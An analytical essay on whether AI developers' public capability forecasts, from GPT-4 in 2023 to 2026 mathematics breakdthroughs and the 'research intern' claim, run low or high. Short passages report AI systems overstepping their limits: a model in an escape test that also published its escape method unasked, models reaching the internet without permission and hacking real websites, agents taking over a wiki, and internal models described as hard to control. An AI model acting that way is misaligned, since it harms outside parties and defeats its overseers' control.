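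By November, employees were describing a larger gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released. Many employees no longer believed the strongest of these could be released safely, because the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

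OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither company disputed that its internal models were much stronger than its public ones.

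Her sources were anonymous, and people worried about a model have more reason to call a reporter than colleagues who are comfortable with it do. "Far more powerful" is also imprecise. But some of the evidence is public. Mills noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results. These proofs show that the internal models are exceptionally good at mathematics. They don't show how much of the lead extends to other work, or how far the public models would have got with the same guidance and computing time.

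Developers have commercial reasons to let the gap grow. Understanding AI argued in April that competitors learn something from every release, and that rivals had copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. A developer that can use its best model to build the next one gives up less by withholding it. But competition also gives developers a reason to release their best models. Anthropic reportedly kept its larger Opus models for internal use during 2024, then began releasing them again, perhaps because OpenAI had a strong competing product.

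Developers sometimes publish what they learn early about their models even when it is unflattering. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI told the site that it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model's potential for cyberattacks had reached the "critical" level of risk in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI stood to lose by the delay, but it told outsiders about the possible danger weeks before they could use the model.

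### What insiders do not know

AI developers have to discover what a model can do by trying it out, whereas a company's finance department can add up its orders. The developers' tests are also becoming less informative. A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, because a better model can't score much higher than the last one. In the August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but with less confidence than before, explaining that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

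The problem was not new. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Models had already outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company had based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They had used the model in their daily work, which made their answers valuable evidence that few outsiders could match at the time. But although they could probably tell that one model was better than another, they would have found it hard to say by how much.

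Insiders can also miss what their models are doing. During a test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers asked an early version to try to escape from a sealed computing environment and message one of them, Sam Bowman. The model emailed him, according to Understanding AI, but it also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. In another set of tests, thezvi noted, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

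Even so, a developer with a finished model has a large advantage over outsiders, because only its staff can run the experiment. The staff cannot run it on a model that does not exist yet.

Developers can predict some things about a model before they finish training it. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI forecast its performance on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was accurate for most of the problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. OpenAI also accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. But the company acknowledged that other abilities were hard to forecast. On one reasoning task, performance had steadily worsened as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

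The olympiad result is a clearer case of surprise. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the model, wrote on X that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best AI can do months before anyone else. He added that this result relied on new techniques and had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. Brown had some reason to play up the surprise, since it made the achievement look greater, and the small team behind the model presumably had more warning than their colleagues. Still, his two statements are consistent, because staff see a capability early once it exists, even if it came from a new method and most of them did not expect it.

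Mythos Preview also exceeded its developer's expectations in one respect. Anthropic wrote that the model's gains were above the trend it had observed in earlier models, so anyone at the company who had simply extended that trend would have predicted too little. The company's August risk report listed as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", meaning as models grow. Mills also reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. That is weaker evidence, because people can be shocked by a result they had thought quite likely, especially if it frightens them.

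Developers have some private information about their future models, such as how much computing power they have bought and which methods look promising in small experiments, but this information is less useful for predicting results that depend on methods nobody has invented yet. A forecast that proved too low is therefore more suspicious if the developer already had the relevant model when it made the forecast. If an Anthropic executive had played down the coming summer's models in March 2026, they would have done so while colleagues were using Mythos Preview. If an OpenAI executive had doubted in 2024 that AI would win an olympiad gold medal the following year, they might simply have been wrong.

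## Developer forecasts that results matched or exceeded

In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly lowered expectations of a model the company had already finished. Two years later he told his followers to lower their expectations, and in November 2025 OpenAI forecast far less for 2026 than its models went on to achieve. The company also set a public research target and announced on schedule that it had met the target. All four statements somewhat resemble earnings guidance. How closely they resemble it depends on what OpenAI knew when it made each one, what outsiders expected at the time, and who gained.

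### "Begging to be disappointed"

In January 2023, ChatGPT was less than two months old and people were speculating wildly about GPT-4. One popular tweet claimed GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Futurism reported that Altman, in an interview with the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC, called this "complete bullshit" and said that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be". He said people seemed to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match human intellect, which OpenAI did not have. He would not say when GPT-4 was coming.

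OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 five months earlier, so Altman was in a position to know that it was much better than the model behind ChatGPT. The company released GPT-4 on 14 March, about two months after the interview. Anyone who took him to mean that it would be a modest improvement underestimated it.

But Altman had not said that. He had denied that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters and that OpenAI had built AGI, and both denials hold up. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, but the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge puts it at about 1.8 trillion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the rumoured number. People who expected AGI were going to be disappointed whatever he told them. To return to the earlier example, he was like a firm that expects to earn $1.00 a share and talks forecasts down from $1.05. Nothing he said clearly lowered expectations below what OpenAI itself expected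 of GPT-4.

Altman told people what GPT-4 was not but gave them no idea how good it was, so some of them guessed low. Tech Newsday's *Altman says people are expecting too much from GPT-4* (2023) reported him as saying that the model would not be a significant leap from GPT-3, which goes well beyond the remarks that Futurism and Fortune (2023) quoted. He could have prevented this by adding that the new model was a big improvement, but he had a business reason not to, since rivals would have learned what was coming. He did give a hint when he said, according to Tech Monitor, that OpenAI would release its technology much more slowly than people would like. OpenAI had by then been holding GPT-4 for five months.

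Futurism wondered whether Altman was playing GPT-4 down to avoid controversy. OpenAI also stood to gain from a launch that impressed people. But companies benefit from guidance because it influences the investors who set their share price, and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, ran its new Bing chatbot on GPT-4 from February, so it did not need Altman's public remarks to judge the model.

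### "Cut your expectations 100x"

By January 2025, some of the excitement that Altman wanted to calm had come from OpenAI itself. In December, the company had announced that it was testing o3, a new reasoning model. Altman then wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he missed doing research "when we didn't know how to create superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025). *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported that some fans took posts like these as a sign that the company had already built AGI in private.

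Noam Brown, a researcher who later worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, was the first to push back, posting that the company had not yet achieved superintelligence. On 20 January Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He said the company had some "very cool stuff" coming but told readers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x".

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version of the new model, on 31 January and o3 itself on 16 April. It presented o3 as its most powerful reasoning model, with record scores on several benchmarks, but not as AGI. The factual part of Altman's post was therefore true. Nobody can check the "100x", because there is no standard unit for measuring expectations.

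In a yearly review of AI predictions, the blogger jessicata found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated AI, though people who make bold predictions about the near future are more likely to be optimists. Aidan McLau, for instance, had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2025. Mathematicians had by then solved one of these seven famous problems, and no AI solved another that year.

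OpenAI also had less to keep secret than in 2023 because it had already announced o3. Outsiders knew roughly what kind of model was coming, although they could not use it yet.

Critics have suggested that this alternation between excitement and restraint is deliberate. A year earlier, after Altman told journalists at Davos that GPT-5 would be "okay", the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge complained that the heads of AI companies raise expectations and then calm people down once the enthusiasm gets out of hand. Excitement can attract investors and recruits, and a well-timed correction can limit disappointment when the product arrives. One of the newsletter's readers suggested another motive, to avoid provoking a new campaign to pause AI development.

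The sequence resembles a walk-down but could have happened without a plan. Researchers excited about their work will post about it, and a chief executive who then finds the public expecting AGI within weeks has good reason to deny that it is coming so soon, whether or not he wants expectations that are easy to beat.

### "Very small discoveries"

The forecast that looks most like a lowball is in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, a blog post of 6 November 2025. OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" that it would have systems capable of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It said it could be wrong but that "this is what our research progress appears to indicate", thereby claiming to draw on inside information. About a week earlier, Altman had been less certain but slightly more ambitious, writing that OpenAI's systems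 might make "small new discoveries" in 2026 and possibly big ones in 2028.

Results matched or exceeded the forecast after about six months. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. By August, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten major open problems, as described in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

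Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and his co-authors judged at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. On average, each result took only about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT's Pro subscribers use.

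One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so a fast method almost certainly does not exist. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Another paper gave a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37 for the best earlier method. In November OpenAI proved that no method can improve on the new exponent, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI had announced on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), that its models had also proved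 the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

The forecast was literally correct, because a system that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture can presumably make very small discoveries too. But most readers would have thought OpenAI expected only very small discoveries at that point, since it forecast anything more significant for two years later. In mathematics, the significant discoveries came more than a year earlier than forecast. OpenAI was forecasting discoveries of every kind, so it may have been more accurate about other fields.

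### What outsiders expected in late 2025

Most outsiders on record were no closer. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (2025), asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. For 2030, the median expert gave a 20.4% chance and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025). Mills reported that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

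These figures probably make the panel look more pessimistic than it was. A solution counted only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, had accepted it, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Some panellists may have expected AI to find a proof by 2030, but too late for the institute to accept it by then.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, considered an easier achievement in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*. A week before OpenAI's forecast, they gave an 18% chance that AI would prove at least one of the conjectures before 2027. By mid-December, they gave it 13%. Guidance could explain the drop, but fewer than 20 people had traded, and the chance of any event by a fixed date tends to fall as time passes without it.

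Mathematicians who followed AI closely were cautious too. In March 2025 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be writing papers on its own that were as good as the best few of 2025. In July he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). Aaronson wrote that September that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (also recorded in Willison 2025).

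Some people foresaw the leap in mathematics, but they were not the ones with the best record of accurate forecasts. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, according to jessicata's list. Early that year, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said that his laboratory might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem.

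OpenAI's forecast was therefore not clearly lower than that of independent outsiders, and may have been higher. Being "pretty confident" of significant discoveries from 2028 is bolder than betting three to one against top-level papers by 2030, although "significant" is a much looser standard than Litt's. A company that guides analysts down has to give a lower figure than theirs. The outsiders had not copied OpenAI either, because Litt made his bet and the panel answered its survey before OpenAI published the forecast. People with nothing to gain had underestimated AI in the same way, as one would expect if OpenAI's error was honest.

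But OpenAI had inside information that outsiders lacked. If the company knew better, it could have avoided suspicion by publishing a forecast close to theirs, so the similarity doesn't show that its forecast was sincere. Judging that requires knowing how much its staff could have known in November 2025.

### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI had the model that had won olympiad gold that July, and presumably had better ones in development. Some evidence of its lead came in February 2026 from First Proof, a challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). The organisers found that the best public models could prove only two of the ten, and outside teams using elaborate combinations of models managed one more. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell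 their own future* reported that Google and OpenAI at least partially solved eight, and named better unreleased models as one possible reason.

These questions were lemmas, smaller steps that mathematicians use to build larger proofs. Solving several of them fits the description "very small discoveries" well. Three months after its forecast, OpenAI was ahead of the public but roughly where it had predicted.

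The steepest progress came later, with one important result in May, ten by August and hundreds in October. Even in August, Brown said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. The November forecast could have been deliberately low only if someone at the company had foreseen this acceleration before most of it happened. Litt's view changed just as quickly. In January 2026 he said that models were at about the level of a contest problem, but The Algorithmic Bridge called that assessment obsolete by May. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his statement that he now expected to lose his bet.

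OpenAI had a reason to make AI sound manageable. In the post with the forecast, it asked that almost all uses of current AI face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and that companies not have to follow different rules in 50 states. Light regulation is easier to argue for if the next year will bring only very small discoveries. But OpenAI also made claims in the post that a company trying to reassure legislators would have done better to leave out. It wrote that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic, that AI would soon do tasks that take a person days or weeks, and that existing systems were more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%.

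OpenAI's spending suggests that it expected rapid progress. Just before the forecast, it had announced plans for $1.4 trillion of computing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. But OpenAI was open about its hopes, which did not depend on mathematics. A company can justify enormous data centres by expecting AI to write software and do office work, without expecting it to prove famous conjectures within a year.

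### The research intern

OpenAI announced its most ambitious target at around the same time. On 28 October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", but said the possible impact made it in the public interest to be open about the goal.

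On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first deadline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

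These figures show heavy use, but they are poor evidence of what the agents achieved. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a workday to the total, so 3.1 agent-workdays does not necessarily mean three extra researchers for every human one, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI itself cautioned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as such measures suggest.

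OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more informative. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That makes "automated" a generous description, although the definition allows for human direction and real interns need help too. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those where the outcome was uncertain.

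Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, and measured and graded the result, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. A listed company also chooses its earnings guidance, but it cannot decide afterwards what counts as earnings. "Intern-level" was a loose standard in October 2025, so OpenAI could have picked a definition in September that its agents already met. Altman had also spoken of running the system on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but the published definition does not require this.

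If OpenAI did stretch the definition, the closest parallel in corporate finance is the adjustment of accruals rather than guidance. A firm that adjusts accruals meets a forecast by improving the reported result. OpenAI would then have had no need for a low target, and this one does not seem low. In 2025, according to jessicata's list, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected it to take three to seven years to automate the job of an engineer who implements and tests a researcher's ideas. Lambert meant the whole job, without a human steering, which is a higher bar than OpenAI later set. Even so, many outsiders would have thought a date 11 months away was early.

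An ambitious target was useful to OpenAI in October 2025. The company announced the target on the day it completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). A company seeking money for computing on that scale gains more from looking close to a breakthrough than from beating a modest forecast. The warning about total failure also made missing the target less embarrassing, so OpenAI could attract attention with the date without fully committing to it.

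This success supported OpenAI's claim to be on course for an automated researcher by 2028. But the news of more capable agents was not entirely reassuring, because the announcement came just after reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, an incident that Fortune (2026) says the company had failed to disclose.

### Evidence that would show intent

OpenAI clearly knew in January 2023 that GPT-4 was better than the models the public had seen, but many people then expected AGI, and Altman's denials were true. Its November 2025 forecast fell far short of the results, but probably reflected the limits of what anyone knew. The research-intern target raised expectations instead of lowering them. These statements all come from one company and attract attention because they look like guidance. They therefore cannot show how often developers forecast low.

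These forecasts show how hard it is to hold a developer to what it predicted. "Disappointed", "100x", "very small" and "intern-level" have no agreed measure, so OpenAI could defend each forecast after almost any result.

Documents from the time could settle much of this. For GPT-4, the most useful would be the internal test results Altman had seen by January 2023 and any notes prepared for the interview. If he planned to leave people thinking the model was a small step, his remarks were expectations management even though they were true.

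For the November 2025 forecast, drafts of the post would show who chose "very small" and why, and training records would show whether the model behind the May result already existed. The forecasts OpenAI gave investors that autumn would be better evidence. If OpenAI told investors to expect major discoveries in 2026, it deliberately understated its public forecast. It was probably just wrong if the two forecasts matched.

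A definition of "research intern" written in October 2025 would show whether OpenAI later relaxed its standard. Full results for tasks lasting several days, including failures and uncertain cases, would let outsiders judge whether its agents met that standard.

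## Developer forecasts that results fell short of

OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" turned out far too low. But eight months earlier, the head of a rival company had made a forecast about programming that turned out too high, and other well-known forecasts by AI developers have also been too high. Such misses should be rare if developers habitually understated coming capabilities.

### Ninety percent of the code

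In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), held on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

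Anthropic had launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, the month before. Until then, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. Amodei was therefore predicting a rise from a few percent to 90% by September, in a field where his company had a new product to promote.

In September, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. The safety research group Redwood Research published a closer analysis a month later. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* generously assumes that Amodei meant Anthropic alone, and estimates that AI was then writing about half of the company's merged code. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the whole company might have been close if one counted scripts that staff ran once and threw away. Amodei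 nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said "on many teams".

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI kept rising, and in January 2026 a spokesperson put it at 70–90% across the company (Fortune, 2026). By May, Anthropic counted more than 80% of its merged code as written by Claude. That is probably an underestimate, because the count misses some of Claude's work. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. The forecast roughly came true at Anthropic, but it took 10 to 14 months instead of three to six. Redwood Research had guessed it would take nine to 15 months.

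If Amodei meant all software, he was much further off. A study published in Science that January, cited by Fortune, found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Such studies lag behind practice, but not by enough to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

The 90% figure was also a weaker measure of AI's effect than it seemed. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion", and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

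*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how AI companies and researchers benefit from using terms that have both a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. The audience hears the everyday meaning, and a speaker who is challenged can say they meant the technical one, even if they didn't intend to mislead. The paper's examples are words such as "reasoning" and "hallucination", but the phrase "writing 90 percent of the code" also has both kinds of meaning.

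### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic made its boldest forecast the same week. On 6 March 2025 the company sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, but in the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Four days later, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners was two, three or maybe four years away, and that he was 70–80% confident. Semafor reported that he expected powerful AI to reach consumers as early as the following year, although Anthropic had not said that it would release such a system. Anyone scoring the forecast has to choose among these versions, and the deadline in Amodei's is not until 2029.

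The website version is the firmest, and it lists four properties that powerful AI would have. By December 2026, AI had some of them.

- **Intellect at the level of a Nobel Prize winner across most disciplines.** AI has reached this level in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, records the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a comparable result in theoretical computer science. "Most disciplines" is harder to establish. Amodei told Patel that his one lasting doubt concerned work that is difficult to verify, such as fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. As of mid-2026, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.
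- **Working alone on tasks for hours, days or even weeks.** METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That is two working days. Anthropic expected tasks that take a person weeks to come within reach in 2027.
- **Using every interface open to a person working at a computer.** In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had climbed from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months, but that unreliability was still holding back deployment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set new records in computer use that April. A high average score is still some way from "all interfaces".
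- **Controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.** Anthropic set no level of skill. An agent that can write software can already send commands to a machine that accepts them, so a lenient judge would pass this one. A judge who wanted AI to run a laboratory as well as a good technician would need much more evidence.

Taken literally, then, the forecast is partly fulfilled with a few months left. But Anthropic also described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests more than the four properties. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, interprets that phrase to mean that AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, nearly all scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly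 could do none of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed. Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

It also worked backwards to conclude that AI would need to be capable of virtually all research engineering (building and running AI experiments) by December 2026. Public evidence falls short of that. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's view that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Even a doubling is far from AI doing the research without people. The unreleased models that employees described to Mills that month may be closer, but outsiders cannot test them.

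The sceptics were wrong too, but they underestimated progress. Redwood Research extended METR's trend and expected models to manage 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview could already do so in April.

Anthropic's own expectations have slipped somewhat. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the country of geniuses was one to three years away. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that at the end of November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building the model, from November to January. The company said that it wanted the time to improve security and alignment. If powerful AI now arrives a few months after early 2027, Anthropic can blame its own caution with some justification. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, since *Anthropic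 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has set even earlier dates. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. In 2025 he said that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure". The blogger Jessica Taylor (jessicata), who collected both forecasts, judged the first mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to score.

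The second forecast, of AI smarter than any human at anything, has less than a month left. AI can now prove theorems that the best mathematicians could not, but meeting the forecast would require it to have no weak spots, and Anthropic found poor judgement in Claude. Musk has in effect postponed the date by a year as each deadline approached.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Altman had steadily raised expectations. In July he said on a podcast that the model had answered a question he could not understand, and that he had felt useless beside it. The night before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars. At the launch he likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student, and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD in any subject.

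Outside tests showed solid progress but no leap. METR estimated that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours. The equivalent task length for o3 was about an hour and a half, and the increase was close to the existing trend. GPT-5 solved about 10% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, fewer than the 16% that xAI's Grok 4 had solved a month earlier. Many users thought GPT-5 was worse than the model it replaced.

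The next day, Altman said that GPT-5 had seemed less intelligent because of a breakdown in the system that sends each question to either a faster version of the model or one that reasons for longer. OpenAI also gave paying users back GPT-4o, an older model it had withdrawn. A week later, Altman admitted to reporters that the company had botched parts of the launch. These explanations were about the launch and did not address the comparison with a PhD-level expert.

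Listed companies tend to set expectations that their results can beat, but OpenAI did not do this with GPT-5, its most anticipated product. The model was finished and Altman had used it, so he was as well placed to do this as any executive before an earnings report. OpenAI gave one cautious signal, in July, when it said that a model as good at mathematics as its olympiad winner was still months away, but this got little attention amid the rest of the publicity.

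### Why famous misses cannot measure bias

Taylor reviewed and scored 11 predictions about 2025. Eight had expected too much of AI, and one, which was her own, had expected too little. Only two of the 11 came from heads of leading AI companies, Musk and Amodei, and she marked both down.

Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and warns that it tilts towards optimists. Selection continues after a prediction is made, because journalists repeat the boldest statements and critics save them for later. Few people go back to check forecasts of moderate progress.

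Deadlines also distort the count. Suppose 90 people predict when AI will pass some test. Thirty each say 2026, 2028 and 2030, and AI passes in 2028. Their average prediction was right, but a reviewer at the end of 2026 can score only the first thirty, all of whom were too optimistic.

To measure developers' bias fairly, researchers would first have to choose a list of speakers, such as the chief executives and chief scientists of the five largest developers, and collect every dated forecast they made over a fixed period, including routine ones in filings and testimony. They would settle what each forecast meant before looking at the result. Scorers who did not know who had made each forecast would give credit for stated uncertainty, so that "may" did not count as "will". Forecasts that had not yet come due would stay in the sample as unresolved. Comparing the forecasts with outsiders' answers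 to the same questions at the time would show whether developers were more optimistic than people without a commercial stake, though not what the speakers privately believed.

Several forecasts that people mocked in 2025 have since come true, though late. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blogger who had marked his calendar to laugh at Amodei's prediction about code after a year decided that Amodei's main mistake was being too facile. Aidan McLau's forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 was less than a year late, though the model that solved one was Claude.

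For anyone preparing for AI, being wrong about the timing by several months matters less than being wrong about the direction. An employer who took Amodei literally would have reorganised its programmers several months too soon, but one who dismissed him would have been unready when the change came. Still, the change took fourteen months, more than twice the six that Amodei allowed, and a forecast for 2027 that slipped in the same proportion would come true around 2029. Coming true eventually also doesn't make a forecast good, since someone who predicted superintelligence for the following year, every year, might eventually be right.

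### Why developers might aim high

One explanation for high forecasts is that promises about a technology can help bring it about by attracting the investment, talent and legitimacy that developers need to build it (Barkett, 2026, *The Compulsory Imaginary*). For example, a laboratory that convinces investors that AI will soon do most office work can use their money to buy the chips it needs to try to build such a system.

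Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which contains Amodei's first description of powerful AI. Altman's essay is short and confident, and Amodei's is ten times as long and full of qualifications, but both men prophesy after saying they are not prophets. Both treat advanced AI as the next step in history, fit its risks into a hopeful story, and make companies like their own seem indispensable to that story. Barkett concludes that the similar style comes partly from the position the two companies share, since rivals would otherwise have reason to sound different.

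A sceptic could call the essays ordinary signalling, since talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and talk of humanity's welfare keeps regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this but thinks it incomplete, because the essays also help create their writers' authority. On either reading, leaders of AI companies have a reason to make high forecasts. But two essays are too few to show how often they do so, and a close reading of the texts can't establish whether anyone believed them.

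Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, focuses on promises that nobody can check. He uses the term "deep hype" for developers' promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date. Because the date is indefinite, the excitement can outlast the usual cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment. Broad technologies suit deep hype best, since a promoter whose first promise fails can move on to another use. Venture capitalists, who back unprofitable companies in the hope of enormous growth, help sustain it.

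This fits talk of curing all disease better than it fits Amodei's forecast about code, which had a deadline and which many people checked. Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote that artificial general intelligence was not technically feasible, a judgement that looks much weaker now that AI has begun settling famous problems in mathematics.

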